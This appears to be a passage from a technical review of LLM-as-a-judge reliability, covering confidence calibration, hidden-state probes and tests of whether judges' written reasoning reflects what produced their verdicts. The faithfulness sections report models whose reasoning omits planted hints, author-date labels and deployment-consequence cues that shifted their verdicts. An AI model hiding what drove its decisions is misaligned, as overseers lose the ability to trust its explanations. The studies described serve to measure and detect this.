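Stated confidence did better only on the check for exaggerated promises. The judge was right about 96% of the time on that check, with only some 19 errors in 476 cases, so chance could explain much of stated confidence's lead. Qi and colleagues also had to run the judge again with an extra output field to get a stated confidence. Kim and Kang's experiment held the answers fixed, but this one did not, and the change of prompt may account for part of the differences between the columns.

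The results differ for judges that compare answers. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested seven judges that reason before choosing the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the maximum token probability for every judge, though Llama-8B was a practical tie, with both at 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. For Qwen-32B, the AUROC was 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.515 for token probability.

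This doesn't show that stated confidence would beat the probability of the verdict token. The maximum-probability scores are almost identical to those for perplexity, which measures how predictable a whole text is, so they probably average over the entire response, most of which is reasoning. Still, these results and Indeed's rule out a general preference for token probabilities. Users who can get both signals should compare them on labelled verdicts from their own task.

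### What refitting can repair

That comparison should use AUROC or recall at the intended threshold, because poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. With labelled verdicts, the user can measure how often the judge was right at each confidence level and replace the judge's number with that rate.

Isotonic regression is a common way to do this. It finds the values closest to the observed results, on the condition that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower value. Suppose a judge has stated three levels of confidence on 250 labelled verdicts:

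| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Refitted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 100 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 100 | 78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The judge was right less often at 95% confidence than at 90%, so the method merges the two levels and assigns both their combined accuracy, 160/200 = 0.80. If this were the judge in the running case, the user should expect a "95% confident" verdict to be wrong one time in five, rather than one in twenty.

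If the judge scores a wrong verdict above a right one, refitting can't reverse that order. A strictly increasing map, such as dividing the gap between two logits by a temperature, doesn't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression can turn a wrong order into a tie, so it can change the AUROC slightly, from 0.53 to 0.55 in the example.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured both properties in four models on 1,000 four-option factual questions. They calculated the token score from the probability of the chosen option. For stated confidence, they showed each model its own answer in a separate prompt and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They fitted the isotonic regression on another 1,000 questions.

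| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after refitting | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Refitting cut the ECE of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.032 or less. For GPT-4o, stated confidence was then better calibrated than the refitted token score, which had an ECE of 0.037, but it was still much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because its AUROC was only 0.546, refitting probably moved most of GPT-4o's stated confidences close to 63.7%, the share of questions it answered correctly. That figure is accurate on average but doesn't help much in judging any one answer.

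The token scores needed refitting too. Before refitting, their ECE ranged from 0.242 to 0.388, worse than stated confidence's for three of the four models. A user who chose between the raw signals by ECE would have picked stated confidence for those three, although the token score ranked the answers better for all four.

For GPT-4o, the best refit divided the logits by a temperature of 4.1. If the judge in the running case were equally overconfident, its post-reasoning score of 0.97 on B would become 0.70. The snap score would need its own temperature because it comes from a different context. Refitting can't fix the saturated scores described earlier.

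These models answered factual questions without reasoning, so the gap in AUROC may be a different size for judges. The two signals were only modestly correlated, at 0.32 to 0.43, which suggests they don't measure quite the same thing. When Kumaran and colleagues let the models decline to answer, each signal helped predict when they would, even after accounting for the other. If a judge is allowed to answer "can't tell", its stated confidence may therefore predict when it will give that answer better than it predicts when the judge is wrong.

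### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer who can train the judge may also be able to improve the ranking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, first examined the confidence that three small reasoning models stated before any such training. On a set of maths problems, the models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, and they tended to give a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

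The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. One version rewards each answer by

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

which is smallest when c = p. With p = 0.6, for example, a model that states 0.95 loses 0.3625 on average, and one that states 0.60 loses 0.24. In theory, then, honesty pays.

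In practice, the model can learn only from the confidences it writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that how often the model already writes a value limits how strongly training can push it towards or away from that value. If the model almost never writes 0.60, that answer is rarely rewarded. They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and compared its results on two sets of maths problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

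To remedy this, they first fine-tune the model on examples with a wider range of confidences. For each question, they sample 50 answers and set each answer's target halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.30, and the targets average 0.60. They then select the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns only the confidence, not the reasoning, from the wrong answers.

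| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Examples only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Examples, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

All the training was on maths. On other questions, the examples alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so the confidence was better calibrated but worse at picking out errors. A judge trained to state its confidence on one kind of verdict could fail in the same way on another. Training only for right answers raised the ECE on other questions to 0.515.

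The scale used to state confidence also matters. With both stages of training, a model that could say only "low", "medium" or "high" had an AUROC of 0.796 in maths, compared with 0.861 for steps of 0.05 and 0.863 for steps of 0.01. The three-word scale loses information that the model could have expressed, but steps finer than 0.05 barely improve the overall ranking. The study did not test judging, and it did not measure recall under a strict limit on false alarms, where finer steps might matter more.

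### Reading confidence from hidden states

A third source of confidence is the judge's internal activity. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Radharapu and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the judge's output, usually from a middle layer, and fitted a linear probe to it. The probe uses a weighted sum of those numbers to estimate the chance that the verdict is right. They chose the weights to minimise the Brier score on labelled verdicts, drawn from a collection of about 23,000 comparisons. The judge needs no training, and the probe adds very little computation to a single run.

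On JudgeBench, which was not in their training data, the probes were better calibrated than stated confidence for all six judges in the main comparison. For Llama-70B, the probe had an ECE of 0.077, compared with 0.145 for stated confidence. On RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated for all six. For a version of Llama-8B fine-tuned as a judge, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007 and the probe 0.190.

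Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the benchmarks. RewardBench is easier, so a judge that nearly always states high confidence is nearly always right, and its overconfidence doesn't show. The probes were trained on harder comparisons, which made their confidence estimates lower. A user whose cases are easier or harder than the training set should expect the probe's estimates to be off too, and should refit the probe.

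The probes improved ranking much less than calibration. On JudgeBench, their AUROC was within 0.02 of that of stated confidence for five of seven judges. It was 0.056 higher for Llama-8B and 0.024 lower for GPT-OSS-20B. The calibration comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled verdicts, while the stated confidence was uncalibrated. A user with the same labels could recalibrate the stated confidence, and results from Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this would remove much of the difference.

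Hidden states don't necessarily hold a better signal. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a probe to predict whether Gemma 3 27B would answer correctly, and the probe's best AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the token score's. But a classifier that Gulati and Wunder trained on internal activity beat the token score when there was little capacity for checking. A probe is worth trying for someone who runs an open-weight judge, has plenty of labelled verdicts and can check only a few new ones. It may need refitting whenever the judge is retrained.

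Users of hosted models can't read hidden states, and many can't get log-probabilities either, so stated confidence may be the only signal they get from a single run. Radharapu and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated when the prompt told the judge to reason about its uncertainty in phrases such as "it is likely that". The user can then recalibrate the stated confidence on past verdicts and check whether it is informative, meaning that the judge is right more often when it states 95% than when it states 80%.

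## Whether the written reasoning produced the verdict

In the running case, the judge writes several paragraphs in favour of B and then chooses B. The paragraphs may describe what moved its preference from A to B, or something else may have moved it. Written reasoning is faithful if it describes what led the model to its verdict, and a post-hoc rationalization if it justifies a verdict that something else produced. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model has its answer before the chain of thought begins, and calls that answer the "pre-committed answer".

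Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. In the earlier dispute about tuning forks, the judge arrived at the wrong option and marked an answer down for disagreeing with it, which may well be how it reached its verdict. A judge can also rationalize its verdict with a reason that happens to be true. It might prefer an answer because a label says an expert wrote it, but cite the answer's accuracy as the reason, and that answer might really be more accurate.

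Some researchers use "faithful" for a third property. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) call reasoning faithful if each step follows from the ones before and no essential step is missing. A reader can assess that from the text alone, though language models do it poorly. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from sound mathematical solutions, three judge models still rated what was left about 3 out of 4 for completeness on average. Faithfulness as used here concerns the link between the text and the model's computation. Reading the text can't establish that link, so researchers have to change something and see what happens to the verdict.

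### Planted cues

The best-known test is to add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that hints could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

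*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, another was a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and a third was a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning relied on it.

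In Young's study, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. This increase doesn't show that models now disclose their reasons more often, because Young's hints were blunter and the grading may have been more lenient.

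Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. The last two resemble material often included in a judge's prompt, such as an expert's comment or a score from a previous round.

It also matters whether the user reads the model's thinking or only its visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related words separately in each. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases the words appeared only in the thinking, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 visible answers. The word lists include common words such as "source" and "evaluation", so a match doesn't always mean that the model acknowledged the hint. Still, a user whose judge hides its thinking and shows only a short explanation will probably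 miss most of the cues the judge used.

### Altering the reasoning

Another group of tests changes the reasoning but keeps the question the same. Lanham and colleagues (2023) shortened the reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the model's answer changed. They found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. The cut-off curves in the section on false alarms come from a version of this test.

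The simplest version of this test replaces all of the reasoning with three dots. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) combines it with a more demanding test, which trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning and then checks whether its answer changes when it is asked to answer without reasoning.

A user can run the three-dot test on any judge that lets them write the start of its reply. In the running case, the user would keep the full prompt, replace the reasoning with "...", and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" again. If A is back near 0.90, the written reasoning changed the verdict to B. If B is still ahead, the reasoning wasn't needed to produce that verdict, and a difference between the two prompts probably caused the conflict.

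An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was false. A model may be able to add 17 and 25 without writing anything down and still give a true account of the sum when asked to show its working.

### An argument for every verdict

Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test specifically for judges. For each possible verdict, they tell the judge that this verdict is correct and have it write an assessment to match. They then put each assessment in front of the judge as if it were its own reasoning, and read the probability of every verdict. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of verdict i after the assessment written for verdict j, the score for verdict i is the average over all n assessments:

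uᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

The judge's original verdict counts as certain if it is the only verdict with a score above a chosen threshold. Here are two invented judges that both originally chose B.

| Judge and verdict | After the argument for A | After the argument for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| First judge, B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Second judge, A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
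| Second judge, B | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the first judge's verdict is uncertain and the second's is certain. Wagner and colleagues tested the method with three open-weight models on five benchmarks. The verdicts it marked as certain matched human ratings more often than the rest.

The test is also evidence about faithfulness, on which the second judge looks worse. Its verdict stays the same whatever reasoning it is given, so the reasoning can't have produced it. The first judge's reasoning does determine its verdict, but an argument for the other side would have led it to the opposite verdict just as easily. If the judge in the running case behaves like the first one, its "B" may depend mainly on which chain of thought it sampled.

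The assessments in this test are deliberately one-sided, so a judge may follow them more readily than its own reasoning. They may also include a verdict that the judge can simply copy, as Xu found with the fact-checking judge. Cutting each assessment off before the verdict would make the test more informative.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Several studies from 2026 try to predict a model's answer from its hidden states before the model writes it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the hidden states towards the opposite decision, the model changed its decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and its reasoning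 often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports similar results for answers to questions.

The difficulty of the question seems to matter. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy recall questions, a probe could identify the final answer long before a reader of the reasoning could, but on hard, multi-step science questions they found genuine reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier benchmark and up to 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe detected a large change in the model's expected answer. If judges behave the same way, a reversal in the middle of the reasoning is more likely to reflect a real change than a show of deliberation.

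Other attempts to find an early answer have failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to repeat the result with a 7B reasoning model. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its probe identified the model's final answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end, the probe identified it 91.5% of the time. The paper doesn't treat this as contradicting the original result, because the model was much smaller and the probe read only 64 tokens at a time.

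*Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that reasons about whether to intervene in a situation. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the input text. The decision became much easier to predict near the end of the reasoning. Some models had to decide first and explain afterwards, so their decisions were fixed before the explanation began.

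None of these five studies tested a judge model. If their results carry over to judges, the reasoning will mostly restate the snap verdict when a comparison is easy, and will influence the verdict more when the comparison takes several steps.

### Judges that leave out what moved them

Studies of judge models have mostly used planted cues. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when that explanation was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. GPT-4o's stated reasons never mentioned the dates.

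*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. The table shows the date-label results for five of the judges. The shift is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when that text was labelled 2025.

| Judge | Shift, factual | Reasons that mention the date, factual | Shift, stories | Reasons that mention the date, stories |
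|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates. Some judges mentioned other labels more often. When labels described the writers of the factual explanations as educated or uneducated, Qwen3-235B mentioned the writer's education in 76% of its reasons and Gemma in 58%.

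Mentioning a factor in the written reasoning doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual pairs, but swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

In both studies, the judge had to write its choice before its reason, so the reason can't have produced the choice. We can therefore learn little from the studies about judges that reason before they decide. The experiments do show that a short explanation written after a verdict is a poor guide to what caused it.

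The judges tested in *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) included a 32B model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, that reasons before giving its verdict. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying what the scores would lead to, such as retraining, shutdown or wider deployment of the model under evaluation. When the sentence said that high scores would lead to deployment, the judge called 23.3% of a set of subtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of the reasoning from 4,560 judgments found no reference to the consequences.

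This evidence is weaker than it looks. On a second benchmark, the same sentence about deployment raised the share of responses called unsafe in all four categories, so it may not shift this judge's verdicts in a consistent direction. The keyword search also may not have worked as intended. It found no matches, even though the keywords included "consequence" and "production", which a judge could easily use when discussing instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

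### Labels on equivalent summaries

The most detailed study of judges' explanations is *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which tested five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should win. When two people compared 100 of the pairs, one called 94 ties and the other 92.

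Tapwal and colleagues showed the judges each pair without labels, and then with labels that attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to traditional software. They call these the true labels, although a language model had written both summaries. In two further conditions, they swapped the labels or replaced them with placebo badges that carried no information. The table shows how many times in 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when prompted for a direct verdict with a brief explanation.

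| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The verdicts changed greatly even though the texts stayed the same. But the judges can't simply have been following the label "language model", because swapping the labels should then have moved them to summary 2, and they still preferred summary 1. Tapwal and colleagues describe this in one place as following the false labels and in another as moving away from them. The presence of labels may have mattered more than their content.

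The explanations changed too, even when the verdict didn't. Mistral's explanations matched the label's description in about 43% of these cases, Llama's in 25% to 35%, and the other three judges' in 10% or less. Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much each explanation differed from the one written without labels, and report distances of 0.75 to 0.81. On their scale, two unrelated texts would score about 0.5, so it's hard to take these values literally.

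They then tried two remedies. One is a "structured" prompt that tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The other, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, puts the evidence first and the scores second:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four headings, quoting the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
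3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the judge writes one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

With the evidence-first protocol, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties when there were no labels and 82% to 93% when there were. The remaining verdicts split almost evenly. With the structured prompt, the judges called 71% to 84% of the pairs ties when there were no labels, but only 8% to 22% with the "true" labels, and nearly all the rest went to summary 1.

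In another test, the judges gave a verdict with the swapped labels and then received the "true" ones. They revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts under the evidence-first protocol, compared with 76% to 85% under the other two prompts. Part of that difference may be a reaction to being corrected. Under the direct prompt, Mistral and Zephyr had always chosen summary 1, whichever labels they were given, yet they revised 76% and 82% of their verdicts when the labels changed partway through.

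The structured prompt also failed in other ways. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone, that summary gained 8 to 14 percentage points under the structured prompt, 4 to 11 under the direct one, and at most 2 under the evidence-first protocol. But the structured prompt doesn't test reasoning before a verdict. It gives the judge criteria to consider, but its output format puts the verdict before the explanation.

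Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and ran each test with a single random seed. This matters mainly for the small differences, since with 1,000 pairs, a change from 540 to 1,000 is far too large to be chance. More importantly, the study doesn't show whether the evidence-first protocol makes judges more accurate, because a judge that called everything a tie would pass these tests perfectly. Before adopting the protocol, a user should check that the judge still picks the winner in pairs where the winner is known. If the labels are irrelevant to the task, deleting them from the prompt takes less work and is more reliable than any protocol.

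### What an unmentioned cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, because an explanation summarizes a very large computation and has to leave things out. In their hint test, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. But some of these explanations passed other tests. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in over 20% of the cases where the reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint, and in one setting in 60% of them.

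They also found that unmentioned hints can act partly through the reasoning. Suppose a judge sees a label saying that an expert wrote answer B. It then describes B's argument as rigorous, gives B credit for rigour and chooses B. The reasoning is incomplete because it omits the label, but the sentence about rigour, which the label prompted, still contributed to the verdict.

To separate incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with a professor's opinion as the hint, this reached almost 90% at k = 16. That sounds high, but it needs only a modest rate per explanation. If each one mentions the hint with probability p, then

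1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9

gives p ≈ 0.13. A user who reads a single explanation would still miss the hint about 87% of the time. With hints in the metadata or in the formatting of examples, sampling more explanations hardly helped.

The rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the 10,276 switches from the earlier study. The rate of acknowledgement was 74.4% with a search for set phrases, 82.6% with the same search plus a panel of language models for unclear cases, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. For the professor's opinion, the second method gave 97.3% and the third 53.9%. Most of that gap comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without clearly relying on the opinion.

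The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the second method and seventh with the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A published faithfulness rate that is a few points higher is therefore a poor reason to choose one judge over another, particularly if the rates come from different studies.

### Whether unfaithful reasoning favours the snap score

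Even if a judge's reasoning is often unfaithful, that doesn't justify ignoring it and trusting the snap score when the two disagree. Reasoning that merely justified the snap verdict would end in the same verdict. Rationalization of this kind makes agreement less informative, but it can't explain why the judge moved from A to B.

Suppose the snap verdict is right 80% of the time. In a share r of cases, the reasoning only justifies the snap verdict, and in the rest it is an independent check that is right 85% of the time. If r is zero, both verdicts are right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases and both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so when they agree, they are right 68/71, or 96%, of the time.

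| Share of cases in which the reasoning only justifies the snap verdict | Chance that an agreed verdict is right | Chance that the reasoned verdict is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 59% |
| 50% | 87% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 100% | 80% | No disagreements |

As r rises, a verdict on which the two agree becomes little more reliable than the snap verdict alone. The last column stays the same because the two disagree only when the reasoning helped produce the verdict. With real judges, the two verdicts tend to share errors, which makes agreement even weaker evidence, and rationalization may be more common on some kinds of item than on others. The 59% also depends on the accuracy of each verdict, so the user needs labelled cases to find the real figure.

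The argument assumes that the snap score shows what the judge would have answered just before reasoning. If the snap score comes from a different prompt, the judge may have already favored B after reading the reasoning prompt, then rationalized it. The user can check this by keeping the reasoning prompt, closing the thinking section while it is still empty, and reading the verdict probabilities at that point. If B is already ahead, the change came from the prompt. If A is ahead and repeated runs still end in B, something in the reasoning pass changed the answer.

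That something may be a mistake, like the scams the model read into the harmless YouTube request described earlier. It may also be a cue, such as a label that has little effect on an immediate answer but could have more once the judge starts writing about the author's expertise.

But the same cues can also sway the snap score, and the evidence for this is stronger. Marioriyad and colleagues had their judges write the choice before the reason, and Tapwal and colleagues used the same order in two of their three prompts. The large shifts in those studies were therefore in verdicts given before any written reasoning. People often cite them as evidence against judges' explanations, but they count at least as much against the snap score.

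In the running case, the user can remove details irrelevant to quality from the prompt, such as authors' names, dates, earlier scores and remarks about the verdict's consequences, and then collect the snap score and reasoned verdicts again. If the snap score changes to B, one of those details was probably keeping it at A. If the reasoned verdicts change to A, the detail was probably affecting them through the reasoning. If neither changes, the user can find the step where the reasoning began to favor B, delete it and everything after it, and have the judge continue from there several times. If the judge keeps reaching B through different reasoning, its verdict doesn't depend on that one step.

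It is often quicker to check the judge's stated reason directly. If that reason for turning against A is a wrong date, the user can look up the date. This check works even if the stated reason didn't produce the verdict.

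## Checking the reasoning against its own verdict

A judge's written reasoning sometimes contradicts its verdict. If a judge praises answer A for three paragraphs and then chooses B, the user has reason to doubt the verdict, whatever caused it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge whether a program met its specification and then explain the verdict, and used GPT-4o to look for explanations that contradicted the verdict. They found 61 contradictions for GPT-4o and 147 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or roughly 2% and 5% of their explanations. In these cases, GPT-4o had nearly always rejected a program and then described it as correct, while Gemini had mostly accepted a program and then pointed out a defect.

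Other mismatches are harder to see. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes two cases in which a judge marking a student's mathematics named the key error but still gave too high a mark. A reader would need the marking scheme to notice that the judge should have deducted more marks for the error.

### VERDI's three measures

VERDI, the method Qi and colleagues developed, looks for mismatches automatically in judges that check claims against a source. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims, label each one as verified, fabricated or not found, and then combine the labels into a verdict. On four of Indeed's checks, this prompt alone made GPT-4.1-mini between 0.2 and 10 points more accurate than a prompt that asked for one overall judgement. VERDI then calculates three measures from what the judge has written, without calling it again:

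step-verdict alignment = steps that support the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

claim-level margin = claims on the majority side / all claims

evidence grounding = length of quotations found in the source / length of all quotations

A quotation counts as found if at least 80% of its tokens match the source. To decide which steps support the verdict, VERDI uses either keyword patterns or a small language model that tests whether one statement supports another. The choice greatly affects alignment's AUROC, and the better method varies by task. On Indeed's check of whether claims about a candidate are accurate, alignment had an AUROC of 0.821 with keywords and 0.666 with the small model. On the check of whether the skills mentioned are relevant, it had 0.528 with keywords and 0.886 with the small model.

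VERDI also counts words, hedging words such as "partially", negations such as "not", and quotations. A logistic regression combines these four surface features with the three measures:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇)))

Each x is one of the seven values, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant b and the weights w come from fitting the formula to labelled verdicts. Alignment had a weight of 0.52 on the accuracy check, so a rise of one standard deviation in alignment, with the other values unchanged, multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by exp(0.52), or about 1.7.

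### A sound verdict with a low score

Qi and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented résumé. The judge has to decide whether every claim in a generated text about a candidate is accurate.

| Claim | What the résumé contains | Judge's label | Verdict the label supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python developer with 5 years' experience | "Python 2019-2024" | Verified | YES |
| Led a cross-functional team of 12 | Nothing about leading a team | Fabricated | NO |
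| Certified AWS Solutions Architect | "AWS SAA-C03, 2023" | Verified | YES |

Under the prompt, the answer is YES only if all the claims are verified and NO if any is fabricated, so the judge correctly answers NO. Qi and colleagues give the alignment as 2/3 because they count two steps as supporting NO. By their definition it is 1/3, because only the fabricated claim supports NO. The claim-level margin is 2/3, but the majority it measures supports YES.

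Their figure for evidence grounding, also 2/3, is doubtful too. The judge quotes two entries from the résumé, and both appear in it. The third item, counted as ungrounded, seems to be the fabricated claim, which the judge had to mention to reject it.

The larger problem, even with the arithmetic corrected, is that counting steps penalizes sound reasoning when one failure decides the verdict. Suppose a text makes ten claims and one is invented. A judge that catches the invention labels the other nine claims as verified, answers NO and gets an alignment of 0.1. A judge that misses it labels all ten as verified, wrongly answers YES and gets a perfect 1.0.

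The low score can even belong to the safer verdict. Suppose each label independently has a 95% chance of being right. A YES on ten claims is right only if all ten labels are right, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A NO that rests on one claim labeled fabricated is wrong only if that label is wrong and the other nine are right. That has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%, so the NO is right about 97% of the time.

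A user reading a single case should therefore apply the prompt's rule to the judge's labels and see whether it gives the same verdict. If it does, the user should next check the labels the verdict depends on. A NO may depend on a single claim, which the user can look up in the résumé. Any of the ten labels could overturn a YES, so the user should start with the claim that has the weakest evidence.

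On the accuracy check, alignment still averaged higher for right verdicts (0.925) than for wrong ones (0.685). But some of that gap may arise because NO verdicts tend to have lower alignment and may also be wrong more often. A user can test this by calculating the AUROC separately for YES and NO verdicts.

### How well VERDI finds errors

Qi and colleagues tested the combined score on three public benchmarks. In SummEval, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with a news article. In FEVER, it decides whether Wikipedia passages support a claim, and in SciFact, it decides whether biomedical abstracts support a claim. The table shows the AUROCs.

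| Judge | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.681 | 0.699 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.654 | 0.648 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.637 | 0.560 | Not reported |

These results clearly improve on the verdict-token probabilities described earlier, which were close to chance or worse for GPT-4.1-mini and the Qwen models. The Qwen results on FEVER are uncertain, though, because they varied widely between the parts of the data used for testing.

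With GPT-5.4-mini, Qi and colleagues also measured how many errors a human reader would see on three of Indeed's checks. VERDI flagged 17.6% to 22.9% of the verdicts, and these included 71.1% to 87.7% of the errors. On the check of relevant skills, that works out to about 82 flagged verdicts out of 369. Of the flagged verdicts, 34 were wrong, and the other 287 contained nine more errors. Qi and colleagues set the threshold where it best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so a user who has to choose it in advance would probably get somewhat worse results.

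The consistency measures account for less of this success than the method's design suggests. On Indeed's checks with GPT-4.1-mini, the surface features alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and all seven features together had 0.832. On FEVER, alignment alone scored 0.529, and the three consistency measures together did better, at 0.704. A simple count of negations scored 0.718, though it may mostly indicate which verdict the judge reached.

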